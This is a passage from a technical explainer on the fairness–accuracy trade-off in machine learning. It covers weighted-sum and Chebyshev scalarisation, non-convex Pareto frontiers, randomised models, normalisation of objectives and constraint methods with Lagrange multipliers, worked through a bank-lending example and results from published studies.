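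A plot of the available models shows why convexity helps. Each model is a point, with prediction loss on the horizontal axis and one fairness measure on the vertical axis, so better models lie towards the lower left. For fixed weights, models with the same weighted sum lie on one straight line. Minimising the sum means sliding this line down and to the left for as long as it still touches a model. With convex losses, the frontier curves towards the lower left corner, and every point on it has a line through it with no model below. The slope of this *supporting line* gives the weights. With three or more objectives, a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent replaces the line.

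The line's slope also shows how to interpret the weights. Along the line, a small fall in F₁ offsets a rise in L that is a₁/a₀ times as large. Where the line touches a smooth frontier, the two have the same slope, so a₁/a₀ is the local exchange rate between the measures. In the bank's one-parameter model with only accuracy and group fairness, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give w = 0.4. Raising w to 0.41 lowers the group penalty by 0.0119 and raises the prediction loss by 0.0081. The rise is 0.68 times the fall, close to a₁/a₀ = 0.4/0.6. At w = 0.8, where the weights are 0.2 and 0.8, a further small fall in the group penalty raises the prediction loss by about four times as much.

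With all three objectives, the Pareto set of this example consists of every w from 0 to 1. Raising w reduces all three losses when w is below 0, and lowering w reduces them all when w is above 1. Between 0 and 1, raising w worsens accuracy and lowering it worsens group fairness. The weighted mean of 0, 1 and 0.4 can take any value in this range, as the theorem requires, but it equals 0 only if accuracy has all the weight. Different weights can also lead to the same model. For example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give the same w = 0.38 as weights of 0.62, 0.38 and 0, so nobody could work out the developer's priorities from the finished model.

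Berk and colleagues' regressions meet the conditions, so a sweep over weights can reach the whole frontier between their losses on the training data. Neural networks don't meet the conditions. Convex losses aren't always enough, because a constraint can make the set of allowed parameters non-convex. In one test problem in *A Hybrid 2-stage Neural Optimization for Pareto Front Extraction* (2021), both objectives were convex but such a constraint produced a non-convex frontier. A weighted sum recovered the frontier correctly in only one of the paper's test problems.

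### A frontier that bulges the wrong way

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, adapt a small example in which fixed weights fail completely. A model has one parameter, x, between 0 and π/2. Its loss is cos x, and sin x measures something that must stay small, such as a fairness gap. The developer sets a *constraint level* ε, the largest acceptable gap, in the gap's own units. The task is to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε.

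As x rises, the cost falls from 1 to 0 and the gap grows from 0 to 1, so every x is Pareto-optimal. If the gap can be at most ε = 0.6, the best choice is the largest allowed x, arcsin 0.6 ≈ 0.644, where the cost is √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8.

If we replace the limit with a penalty, we minimise cos x + c sin x. The second derivative is −(cos x + c sin x), which is negative throughout, so the curve is a dome and its lowest point is at one of its ends. The sum is 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2. Every weight below 1 therefore gives x = π/2, which ignores the gap entirely, and every weight above 1 gives x = 0, which removes the gap but makes cos x as large as possible. At c = 1 the two ends tie, so no weight gives x = 0.644.

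Minimizing the weighted sum doesn't select x = 0.644, even when the weight c matches the exchange rate there. At that point, a small fall in the gap raises the cost by 0.75 times as much, which suggests c = 0.75. With that weight, however, the sum reaches its maximum, 1.25, at x = 0.644. The line of equal sums is tangent to the frontier there, but the rest of the frontier lies on the side where the sum is lower.

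Because cos²x + sin²x = 1, this frontier is a quarter circle that bulges away from the good corner, and supporting lines touch it only at its ends. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a set of lecture notes, gives the general rule that a weighted sum finds only the extreme solutions on such a frontier. Many frontiers bulge this way in only one place, forming a dent. A weighted sum then misses the models in the dent, and a tiny change in the weights can make the trained model jump from one side to the other. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a developer can't easily check for a dent at the constraint level, because finding the frontier there means solving the constrained problem first.

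Dents in the Pareto frontier also arise by chance when a developer chooses among a finite number of candidates. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) considers two objectives and points scattered uniformly at random over a square. As the number of points grows, weighted sums can reach on average between one half and five sixths of the Pareto-optimal points, and about 70% in simulations. A follow-up, *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2015), shows that with d objectives the unreachable share is at least (d − 1)/(4d − 2), which is one sixth for two objectives, one fifth for three and nearly a quarter for nine. Trained models are not random points, so these shares don't carry over directly to a real collection of models.

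### Choosing between two models by lot

In the cosine example, the developer can do better by keeping both end models and choosing between them at random. Choosing x = 0 with probability 0.4 and x = π/2 with probability 0.6 gives an average gap of 0.6 and an average cost of 0.4, half that of the best single model with the same gap. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) makes this argument for neural networks in general. The expected losses of a random choice between two networks lie on the straight line between the losses of the two, so random choice fills in every dent in the frontier, and weighted sums can then reach all of it. Alabi and colleagues use the same fact when they choose randomly among classifiers.

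The weights still don't determine the odds. At c = 1, every lottery between the two ends has the same weighted sum, 1, and at any other weight one of the ends has a better sum than every lottery. The odds of 40 to 60 come from the constraint level. The reply is still a good one, because the trade-off that a weighted sum misses in this example is worth having only if the developer must use one deterministic model, which always gives the same answer for the same file.

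Whether such mixing works for a fairness measure depends on the measure's formula. Approval rates and error rates have fixed denominators, so a lottery's rates are the averages of the two models' rates. The resulting gap is never larger than the average of the two gaps, and it can be smaller if they have opposite signs. Predictive parity lacks this guarantee because it compares precision, whose denominator is the number of approvals and so varies between models. Suppose the bank's first model makes 500 loans in group A, of which 400 are good, and 200 in group B, of which 160 are good. The second approves all 1,000 applicants in A, of whom 500 would repay, and 100 in B, of whom 50 would. The first model's precision is 0.8 in both groups, and the second's is 0.5 in both. If the bank flips a fair coin for each applicant to choose the model, expected precision is 900/1,500 = 0.6 in A and 210/300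 = 0.7 in B, so the lottery has a gap of 0.1 even though neither model has one.

The effect of the lottery also depends on whether the bank draws once or separately for each applicant. Suppose one model approves 50% of A and 20% of B, the other approves 20% of A and 50% of B, and the bank picks between them at even odds. With a separate draw for each applicant, both groups have an expected approval rate of 35%. With a single draw for everybody, the gap is always 30 points, and the draw only decides which group it favours. In the cosine lottery, too, a developer who draws once has a 60% chance of ending up with a gap of 1, far above the limit of 0.6.

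Separate draws fix the group rates, but they can give two applicants with identical files different decisions, which is a problem for individual fairness. One could answer that similar people still have similar chances, and that individual fairness should compare chances rather than decisions. This answer is stronger when several people have equal claims to something that can't go to all of them, because a lottery respects those claims better than an arbitrary ranking would. The bank's lottery is harder to defend in those terms, because it decides which of two rules an applicant faces, and one rule may be better than the other. An applicant whom the other model would have approved could fairly ask for another draw.

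Sometimes, though, only a lottery meets the fairness criteria. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish action fairness, where people with the same features have the same chance of a favourable decision in both groups, from outcome fairness, where they have the same expected benefit. Suppose that, among people with the same features, members of group B do 1 unit better than members of group A if refused and 3 units worse if approved. Approving everyone with probability 0.25 makes the expected benefits equal, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3, and no other common probability does. Bian and colleagues prove that a policy can satisfy both criteria only if, among people with the same features, whatever those are, neither group does better under both decisions. The policy is then essentially unique.

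In other cases no lottery is necessary. In *Fairness vs Performance*, Wilms and Heitz (2026) consider all possible rules for a yes-or-no decision, including random rules and rules that use a person's group. They prove that when the objectives are the decision maker's utility and a single group fairness score, every Pareto-optimal rule applies a deterministic threshold to people's chances of success, with a separate threshold for each group. The idea is easiest to see with demographic parity. If the bank approves someone in group A with a 40% chance of repaying and refuses someone in A with a 60% chance, swapping the two leaves the approval rate unchanged and improves the loans. Such swaps are possible under any rule that isn't a threshold rule.

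In this set-up, a rule gives every applicant a chance of approval between 0 and 1, and any average of two rules is also a rule. Expected accuracy is linear in these chances, and gaps in approval rates or error rates are absolute values of linear functions. The problem is therefore convex, so a weighted sum of accuracy and any number of such gaps can reach the whole frontier. If a bank's frontier for these measures has a dent, the cause is a restriction on the models, such as a network too small to express the best rules or a short list of candidates. Measures such as predictive parity, whose denominators depend on the decisions, can cause dents even without such a restriction.

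### Chebyshev scalarisation and the constraint method

A developer who needs one deterministic model can change the objective instead. *Chebyshev scalarisation* minimises the largest of the weighted losses rather than their sum:

max{a₀|L − L*|, a₁|F₁ − F₁*|, …, aₖ|Fₖ − Fₖ*|}.

L* and the Fᵢ* are the best values that each loss can reach on its own, and together they form the *ideal point*. In the cosine example, both are zero. With a weight of 3/7 on the cost and 4/7 on the gap, the two weighted losses are equal at x = 0.644, since 3/7 × 0.8 = 4/7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.34. A larger x raises the weighted gap and a smaller x raises the weighted cost, so x = 0.644 minimizes the larger of the two. Other weights reach every other point between the ends.

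The weights also have a different meaning in the Chebyshev objective. In a weighted sum, they set how much of an increase in one loss offsets a given decrease in the other. In this example, the Chebyshev minimum makes the weighted losses equal, so the weights determine the ratio of the losses themselves. The cost is 0.8 and the gap is 0.6, a ratio of 4 to 3, which is the inverse of the ratio of their weights.

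The maximum depends only on the largest loss, so two models can tie even when one is better on another loss, and the result may be only weakly Pareto-optimal. Bian and colleagues break such ties with a second step that picks the model with the lowest sum, a method from the 1980s. The maximum also has a kink where a different loss becomes the largest, which is awkward for gradient descent. The ideal point may also be unknown. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) compares several objectives for reinforcement learning. On strongly non-convex frontiers, a smoothed Chebyshev objective was the most robust, but it needed an estimate of the ideal point, updated during training.

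The *constraint method* minimises one loss and puts a limit on each of the others. Like Chebyshev scalarisation, it can reach every Pareto-optimal model without assuming convexity. The developer can reach a given Pareto-optimal model by setting each limit to that model's loss on the corresponding objective. If another model within the limits had a lower value of the minimised loss, it would be better on one objective and no worse on the others, so the given model would not be Pareto-optimal. The developer must set a limit for each fairness measure, and some combinations of limits may be impossible to meet.

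These results concern exact minimisers. Training a neural network rarely finds one, so experiments have to show whether the theoretical advantage survives.

### Does the choice of objective matter in practice?

*The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (Wei and Niethammer, 2021) was the first well-known fairness study to try Chebyshev scalarisation. Wei and Niethammer observed that nearly all methods that intervene during training used a weighted sum. Their objective had two terms, prediction loss and one fairness penalty. The penalty estimated how much a person's race or gender affects the network's internal values, with most weight on people whose other features are about equally common in both groups. They rescaled both terms to run from 0 to 1, a step they found crucial, and trained with 15 weights on each of 100 random splits of the data, producing 1,500 networks for each method and dataset.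 They then discarded every network that another one beat on the test data.

| Method | Adult, gender | Adult, race | Recidivism, race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chebyshev, penalty on one layer | 44 | 33 | 89 |
| Chebyshev, penalty on all layers | 27 | 27 | 53 |
| Adversarial training | 13 | 9 | 27 |

The figures, which are the numbers of networks left, appear to favour Chebyshev scalarisation, but the rival method differed in more than how it combined the losses. It had no penalty on the internal values, and its adversary saw only the prediction. The count also used a measure close to the one the Chebyshev networks had trained on. A weighted sum of the same two terms would have been the right comparison. Wei and Niethammer reported that many weights gave nearly identical networks and that Chebyshev training often produced dominated ones, probably because the optimisation was imperfect.

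*Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) comes closer to a direct test. On the Adult data, it compares a weighted sum with a search method that can find exact solutions on non-convex frontiers. The two frontiers looked similar, so there is little sign of a large non-convex section on this dataset. The search method needed fewer weight settings to cover most of its frontier, but its guarantee holds only on the training data.

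Bian and colleagues report a bigger difference when two fairness measures conflict. They illustrate the problem with three policies, with action and outcome gaps of (0, 0.7), (0.4, 0.66) and (1, 0.5). On the straight line between the first and third points, an action gap of 0.4 corresponds to an outcome gap of 0.62. The second policy lies above that line, so no weighted sum selects it. Chebyshev scalarisation with equal weights does select it, because it minimises the larger of the two weighted gaps, which is 0.33 for the second policy, 0.35 for the first and 0.5 for the third.

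The three points that Bian and colleagues print correctly show how a weighted sum can miss a policy, in this case the second. But their formulas don't support their claim that this policy has the highest value for the decision maker. Under those formulas, the first policy has the highest value, at 1.19 against 1.17 for the second. The third policy's outcome gap is also 0.9, not the printed 0.5, so both other policies dominate it and a weighted sum can reach the second.

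Bian and colleagues' method collects the policies that are Pareto-optimal for the two fairness measures, then picks the one with the highest value. They compare it on two datasets with a version that collects policies using weighted sums. The first dataset has 18,276 Belgian motor insurance records, with partly simulated premiums, and the policy classifies each driver as low-risk or high-risk. The second covers 335 applicants to an entrepreneurship programme for students. Gender is the protected attribute in both, and smaller gaps are better.

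| Data | Method | Value | Action gap | Outcome gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Highest value, no fairness | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| | Weighted sum | −10.17 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| | Chebyshev | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Entrepreneurship | Highest value, no fairness | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| | Weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| | Chebyshev | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

On the insurance data, the weighted sum produced an extreme policy, as in the cosine example, with no action gap and a large outcome gap. The Chebyshev policy had a very small action gap, and its outcome gap was less than half as large. On the entrepreneurship data, the Chebyshev policy had smaller gaps of both kinds at the same value. But when Bian and colleagues repeated that comparison with a causal definition of fairness, the two methods had equal outcome gaps and nearly equal action gaps (0.09 and 0.10).

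The comparison is also less clear because both methods accept policies within a fixed slack of the best score, to allow for estimation error. If the formula for the insurance data also applied to the 335 applicants, the slack was about 0.26, larger than either gap under the Chebyshev policy. The results may therefore depend as much on which near-best policy was chosen as on the objective. The method also considers value only at the end, so if a doubly fair policy exists, it is the only candidate, however little value it has.

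### Searching for the frontier without weights

Some methods look for Pareto-optimal models without fixing weights in advance. Gradient-based search computes the slope of each loss separately and looks for a step that lowers them all. One way to find such a step is to compute the average of the slopes, with convex weights, that is closest to zero. If this average isn't zero, a small step in the opposite direction lowers every loss. Otherwise no such step exists, and the model is *Pareto-stationary*. In the cosine example, every x between the ends is Pareto-stationary because one slope is always positive and the other negative. This kind of search can therefore stop at models that no weighted sum would select, but on this frontier it would never move from its starting point.

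*APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) adds two more ways to choose a step. It gives more weight to losses that are improving slowly, and it tries random weights when progress stalls. It has one objective for prediction and one for each protected attribute, and it can treat combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, as separate groups. On Adult, the gaps in approval rates and true positive rates for the first protected attribute both fell to zero. Accuracy was 76.1%, compared with 83.3% for an ordinary network.

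Those zero gaps are less impressive than they look, because a model that made the same prediction for everyone would also have none. On Adult, where about 76% of people earn $50,000 or less, predicting this for everyone would roughly match the program's accuracy. On German Credit, where about 70% of applicants are good risks, the program reached zero gaps for the second attribute with 70.5% accuracy, about what approving everyone would give. A fixed weight may be part of the reason, because the combined loss in Mondal and colleagues' set-up gives prediction a weight of only 0.1. One of the rival methods in their comparison kept 82.7% accuracy on Adult with gaps of 0.096 in approval rates and 0.062 in true positive rates, which many developers would prefer.

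Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate models or settings, changes them at random, and discards those that others dominate. It doesn't need slopes, so it can work directly with hard decisions. Mondal and colleagues' table includes one such method, by Nagpal and colleagues (2024), which handles accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness together. On four of the five datasets, its results are identical to those of a different method, which suggests a copying error. On the fifth, a collection of celebrity photographs, it matched the ordinary network's accuracy of 85.9%, but its gap in approval rates was slightly larger, at 0.209 against 0.205. The table is therefore poor evidence for or against evolutionary search.

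For yes-or-no decisions, Wilms and Heitz use a more direct method. Because the best rules for a single fairness score set a separate threshold for each group, they estimate each person's chance of success, try a grid of thresholds for each group, and keep the combinations that no other combination beats. On the Adult dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to 5,000 people, tried 100 × 100 pairs of thresholds, and measured accuracy and the gap in approval rates on 40,222 other people. Their frontier clearly dominated the one from a gradient-based method by Liu and Vicente (2022).

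The threshold method may do better partly because it uses a person's group, which Liu and Vicente's models don't take as an input. But it was also ahead at the point of highest accuracy, where the best threshold is the same for both groups. Wilms and Heitz attribute this to the gradient-based models' blurred thresholds. At a gap of 0.05, those models had learned roughly separate thresholds for the two groups from the other features, so a developer who avoids group thresholds for legal reasons may end up with something similar without noticing.

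The computed frontier depends on good probability estimates. Its rules avoid waste, but they can still treat people within a group unfairly, in ways few would accept. In one simulated population, Wilms and Heitz measured fairness by the average benefit to each group, where an approved person gains 1 unit after a success and loses 1 after a failure. When the gap in average benefit was below 0.18, the best rules approved the *least* promising members of one group.

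Their theorem covers only one fairness score at a time, so it leaves out equalised odds, which involves two. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) also defines its frontier over all classifiers, but it compares accuracy with only one fairness gap at a time. Nearly all of this work uses few objectives.

| Work | How it finds compromises | Objectives |
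|---|---|---|
| *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* | weighted sum, one weight from 0 to 1 | 2 |
| Wei and Niethammer | Chebyshev scalarisation | 2 |
| Wilms and Heitz | grid of group thresholds | 2 |
| Bian and colleagues | Chebyshev for two fairness measures, then highest value | 3 |
| Mondal and colleagues | gradient-based search | prediction, plus one for each protected attribute |
| Rahman and colleagues | weighted sum | up to 9, often 3 in experiments |

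Rahman and colleagues can combine accuracy and all eight of their measures in one sum, but in their experiments they often use only two of the measures so that they can plot one against the other. The number of weight settings grows quickly as objectives are added. If convex weights move in steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two objectives, 66 for three and 43,758 for nine. The usual approach trains a separate model for each setting. Tran and colleagues avoid this by training a single network that takes the weights as input and outputs the parameters of the matching model. Their guarantee that this covers the whole frontier again assumes convex losses.

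## Why is it hard to choose the weights?

Even if the bank has settled how much it cares about accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness, and its data stays the same, it still has to turn those priorities into numbers. In the one-parameter example, weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gave w = 0.38. The same priorities could have led to a quite different model, depending on how the bank measured each penalty, how many measures it used and how it searched.

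### The units of each penalty

If the bank measured the group gap in units a tenth as large, the squared penalty would be 100 times as large. With the same weights, the best model would be

w = (0.3 × 100 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.5 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2) ≈ 0.98.

A change of units would give the bank almost complete group fairness but raise its prediction loss from 0.144 to 0.96. Ramirez and colleagues conclude more generally that a penalty coefficient has no meaning on its own, because the losses may have different units.

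A weight that worked in one project is a poor guide to the next. In *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on US census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. They chose a weight of 3 for Oklahoma, where the penalty compared two racial groups, and 0.4 for Virginia, where a penalty with a different formula compared five marital statuses. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) uses a penalty whose size varies between datasets even when the formula is the same and the input features are put on the same scale, so the developer has to find a new range of weights each time.

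The usual repair is *normalisation*, which rescales each loss to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled loss = (loss − best value) / (worst value − best value).

*Effects of Objective Normalization on Regions of Interest* (2026) defines each loss's best and worst values as its smallest and largest values on the Pareto frontier. The worst values form the *nadir point*, the opposite of the ideal point. In the one-parameter example, the prediction loss and the group penalty already run from 0 to 1, while the individual penalty runs from 0 to 0.36. Dividing the individual penalty by 0.36 moves the best w only from 0.38 to 0.385. With normalisation, the best w stays at 0.385 even if the group penalty is multiplied by 100.

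Normalisation solves the problem of units, but it makes the result depend on models that the bank would never choose. Suppose the bank rules out every model with w above 0.7. Its choice of w = 0.385 is well below that limit, but the ranges used for rescaling change. The prediction loss now runs from 0 to 0.49, the group penalty from 0.09 to 1, and the individual penalty from 0 to 0.16. With the same three weights, the rescaled sum is now lowest at w = 0.32 instead of 0.385.

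The bank also needs to know where the frontier ends. *Investigating Normalization in Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (2023) points out that the true ideal and nadir points are unknown in most real problems, and that the nadir point is generally harder to approximate. A developer can find the best value of a loss by minimising that loss alone, but finding its worst value on the frontier requires knowing the whole frontier.

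Even with perfect normalisation, equal weights treat the full range of one loss as being as important as the full range of another, and the bank may disagree. In *The weighted sum method for multi-objective optimization*, Marler and Arora (2010) identify fundamental deficiencies in using weights to state preferences in advance.

### Different weights, same model

The weights mentioned earlier, 0.62 on accuracy and 0.38 on group fairness, give w = 0.38, and so do weights of 0.05 on accuracy and 0.95 on individual fairness. Any average of these two sets of weights also gives the same model. Two developers with nearly opposite views of fairness could therefore agree on the model and not discover their disagreement until the data changed. *A Novel Method to Analyze and Decompose the Weights* studies the same effect in linear problems, where the weights that yield a given solution fill a polyhedron.

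Evenly spaced weights don't always give evenly spread models either, as de Weck and Willcox warn in lecture notes from MIT. If the one-parameter example includes only accuracy and group fairness, with a weight λ on the group penalty, the best model is w = λ/(1 + λ). Raising λ from 0 to 1 moves w from 0 to 0.5, halfway across the frontier, but raising it from 9 to 10 only moves w from 0.90 to 0.91. A developer who tried every whole number from 0 to 10 would train one model at the accurate end of the frontier and ten in the fairer half, with none between w = 0 and w = 0.5.

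### Counting one concern twice

Equal weights on accuracy, group fairness and individual fairness give w = 1.4/3, or about 0.47. Suppose the bank measures group fairness in two ways, by approval rates and by error rates, and both penalties equal (w − 1)². If each of the four losses gets a quarter of the weight, w rises to 0.60 because group fairness is counted twice, even though the bank cares no more about it than before.

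Common fairness measures overlap. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) applied eight methods for reducing bias to 32 prediction tasks. For each of the 256 combinations, it recorded the change in the gap in selection rates, the gap in true positive rates, and the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The changes in all three were positively correlated. Some of the overlap comes from the definitions, because the average includes the gap in true positive rates.

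One response is to use fewer measures. *Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (2021) estimates the correlations between measures in a given context and looks for a small set that can represent all the others. *Fair Enough* (2021) clusters measures for much the same purpose.

A correlation can mislead, though, because it depends on how unfair the model is to begin with. When the bank moves from its starting rule to the equal-errors rule, its approval gap falls from 0.30 to 0.18 and its gap in false positive rates falls from 0.15 to zero, so the two measures look like duplicates. To lower the approval gap further, the bank must reintroduce an error gap or make less accurate decisions. If it had dropped one measure because of the early correlation, it would have missed this conflict.

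Tavory, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Yielding Fairness*, avoid the double count in another way. They study companies that block suspicious payments, which prevents fraud but gives up revenue. An *objection* arises when the company's rule blocks a payment that another accepted rule, such as one based only on expected losses, would allow on the same budget. If each accepted rule has its own weight, a blocked payment that two of them would allow adds to the penalty twice. Tavory and colleagues propose a single term that counts each such payment once. This works because each objection concerns one payment. It would not work for a gap in approval rates, which is measured between two whole groups and so has no individual case to count once. The single term also makes the penalty for a blocked payment no larger when every other accepted rule would allow it than when only one would.

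### The cost of the search

A grid search over convex weights in steps of 0.1 takes 66 training runs for three objectives and 3,003 for six. With six objectives, halving the step raises the number of runs to 53,130. One of the small networks in Ramirez and colleagues' experiments took about eight minutes to train, and at that speed 3,003 runs in a row would take about 17 days.

A coarse grid takes less computation, but a model can respond very unevenly to changes in the weight. The table shows two sweeps. In the first, from *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, a network estimates the wages of 1,200 employees, with a constraint on its average error for each of ten overlapping groups. The second is Kliachkin and colleagues' test on the Oklahoma data, where an untrained network has a loss of about 0.7.

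| Task | Weight on the penalty | Prediction loss | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 0.01 | 0.0827 | 1 of 10 constraints met |
| | 1 | 0.0924 | 1 of 10 |
| | 10 | 0.0938 | 9 of 10 |
| | 100 | 0.0933 | 10 of 10 |
| Income | 0 | 0.406 | violation of 0.020 |
| | 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| | 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| | 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| | 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

In the wage task, raising the weight from 0.01 to 1 increased the error by 12% without satisfying any more constraints. In the income task, a weight of 1 halved the violation without visibly hurting performance, but at a weight of 4 the network learned almost nothing. On a third dataset, of 2,102 small-business loans, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* reports that small increases in the weight often led the network to predict the same outcome for every applicant, so the experiment omitted the tuned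 penalty.

Random search is one way to reduce the number of training runs. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) draws the weights for several groups at random on a logarithmic scale, tests each set by five-fold cross-validation and keeps the one with the best score. The score is a weighted average of rescaled accuracy and rescaled fairness, so the user still has to choose one number, the weight α. *Insights into Weighted Sum Sampling Approaches for Multi-Criteria Decision Making Problems* (Williams, 2024) considers how to sample weights without redundancy.

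Ordinary training settings, such as the size of the network, add to the work because the best settings may change with the fairness weight. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) tunes these settings once, with no fairness penalty, and reuses them for all 20 weights from 0 to 0.95. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* also reuses settings tuned without the penalty during its search, but notes that they may not be the best once the penalty applies, and tunes them again for the weight it selects. Neither procedure identifies a correct weight. *Decision-centric fairness* states that objective tuning is often impossible, so it compares the resulting models by Pareto-optimality.

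### Small groups and noisy penalties

The bank has to estimate its fairness measures from the people in its data. Suppose a model approves exactly 80% of would-be repayers in every group, and the bank compares 500 repayers from one group with 20 from another. The two measured rates will differ by chance. The average squared gap equals the variance of the measured gap, which is 0.16/500 + 0.16/20, or about 0.0083. A perfectly fair model therefore gets the same average penalty as a model with a true gap of 0.09 would get on unlimited data. Training then reduces the measured gap partly by fitting chance characteristics of those 20 people.

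The frontier that a developer sees is therefore only an approximation of the frontier on new data. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, point out that some models that are Pareto-optimal on validation data are not Pareto-optimal on test data. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) shows theoretically that, with enough data, the Pareto-optimal models on a sample include good approximations to all the truly Pareto-optimal ones. But some of the other models in the sample's Pareto set may be close to a truly Pareto-optimal model on only some of the objectives, and the paper leaves open how to identify them.

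A larger search makes this worse, because the best of 3,003 candidates is more likely to have come out best by luck. In tests on 32 synthetic datasets, *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* chose penalty weights on validation data, and the resulting models still often violated their constraints. One setting had 11 violations, with a gap seven times larger than the target in seven of them and more than 15 times the target in four. Tavory and colleagues found a related problem on data from ten public sources, where every repair they fitted to a group objective raised the level of objections for some group on held-out data.

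### Stating constraint levels instead of weights

Ramirez and colleagues argue that developers should often stop choosing weights. If a requirement is non-negotiable, the developer should state the constraint level and let the optimisation find the weight. First, when the losses are not convex, as in the cosine example, the right weight may not exist. Second, finding a weight that does exist takes repeated training runs. In one of their experiments, it took seven runs with different penalty weights to get a network to use about half of its connections, to within one percentage point. Third, constraints make developers more accountable, because others can see and contest a change in the permitted gap from 0.05 to 0.10. Lowering a fairness weight also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

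The standard technique uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight on a constraint that the optimisation sets itself. To minimise a prediction loss L subject to F ≤ ε, training works on

L(θ) + λ(F(θ) − ε)

and repeats two updates:

1. λ ← max(0, λ + η × (F(θ) − ε)), where η is the multiplier's step size.
2. θ ← θ − (model's step size) × (slope of the expression above with respect to θ).

The first update raises λ while the model violates the constraint and lowers λ, but never below zero, when the model more than satisfies the constraint. The second is an ordinary training step with λ as the penalty weight. If η is zero, λ never changes, so the penalty weight stays fixed.

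In the one-parameter example, suppose the bank minimises w² and allows a group penalty of at most 0.36. The constraint (w − 1)² ≤ 0.36 requires w to be at least 0.4, so the best model is w = 0.4. The updates below start from w = 0 and λ = 0, with a step size of 1 for the multiplier and 0.1 for the model.

| Step | Group penalty minus 0.36 | New λ | New w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.640 | 0.640 | 0.128 |
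| 2 | 0.400 | 1.040 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.153 | 1.193 | 0.398 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 1.196 | 0.462 |
| 5 | −0.071 | 1.125 | 0.491 |

The model overshoots to about 0.50, the multiplier λ falls, and after some smaller swings w settles at 0.4 and λ at 2/3. The final λ is the exchange rate between group penalty and prediction loss at the constraint level, so lowering the permitted group penalty by a further 0.01 would raise the prediction loss by about 0.0067. If the bank multiplied its group penalty by 100, the constraint level would be 36 instead of 0.36 and λ would end up 100 times smaller, but w would still be 0.4.

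### Twenty weights against twenty step sizes

Ramirez and colleagues tested the two approaches on 400 artificial points, split evenly between two classes that a straight line can separate. The model had to classify the points while giving class 0 an average predicted probability of at least 70%. Only half the points belong to that class, so meeting the constraint lowers accuracy. They tried the same 20 numbers, zero and 19 values from 0.0001 to 100, first as fixed penalty weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier.

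None of the 20 penalty weights brought the average to the 70% target. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. With the multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target. The five smallest, one of which was zero, raised the multiplier too slowly. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest. Runs with the multiplier took about 5% longer on average.

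The experiment shows that a developer needs to choose the penalty weight carefully, but not the step size. A suitable penalty weight could still exist, and Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer grid may well contain one between 1 and 2.15. The multiplier settled at 1.83, which would be the obvious value to try. The comparison of accuracy is also a little unfair to the penalty, because its closest model gave up accuracy to exceed the target, with an average of 75%, while the other model only just met it.

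Results on real data are more mixed. On the Virginia census data, Kliachkin and colleagues found that a tuned penalty and three constrained methods performed comparably. The penalty needed extra runs to find its weight, and its results were sensitive to that weight, while one constrained method was much less sensitive to its own settings. But on the Oklahoma data, they found no step sizes that let another constrained method meet the constraint while keeping the loss as low as the rival methods did. They know of no algorithm with a convergence guarantee for this general kind of problem.

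### Where constraints fall short

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements, but many fairness goals are more flexible. A bank that prefers smaller gaps but has no particular threshold gains little from inventing one. With a constraint level of 0.36, it would reject a model with a group penalty of 0.37 however accurate the model was, and it would see no benefit in reducing the penalty to 0.30 even if accuracy barely fell. A weighted sum handles both cases more sensibly.

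The updates can also fail to settle. In the cosine example, plain updates circle around the solution or get stuck at one end. Ramirez and colleagues had to add damping, which makes the multiplier respond to how fast the violation is changing as well as to its size. This found the right answer at every constraint level they tried. But someone must choose the strength of the damping, and with small random batches the multiplier also reacts to noise in the measured violation.

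A model can also meet a constraint in training and violate it on new people. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) describes this on the Adult income data, where the constraint for Black people rested on 345 positive training examples. The constrained models had much smaller violations than an unconstrained model in training and validation, but did no better on the test data. Another task had 16 constraints for different regions, some with very little data. Violations there ranged from 0 to 0.095 in training and from 0.075 to 0.19 in testing. Training and test results were much closer on the larger datasets.

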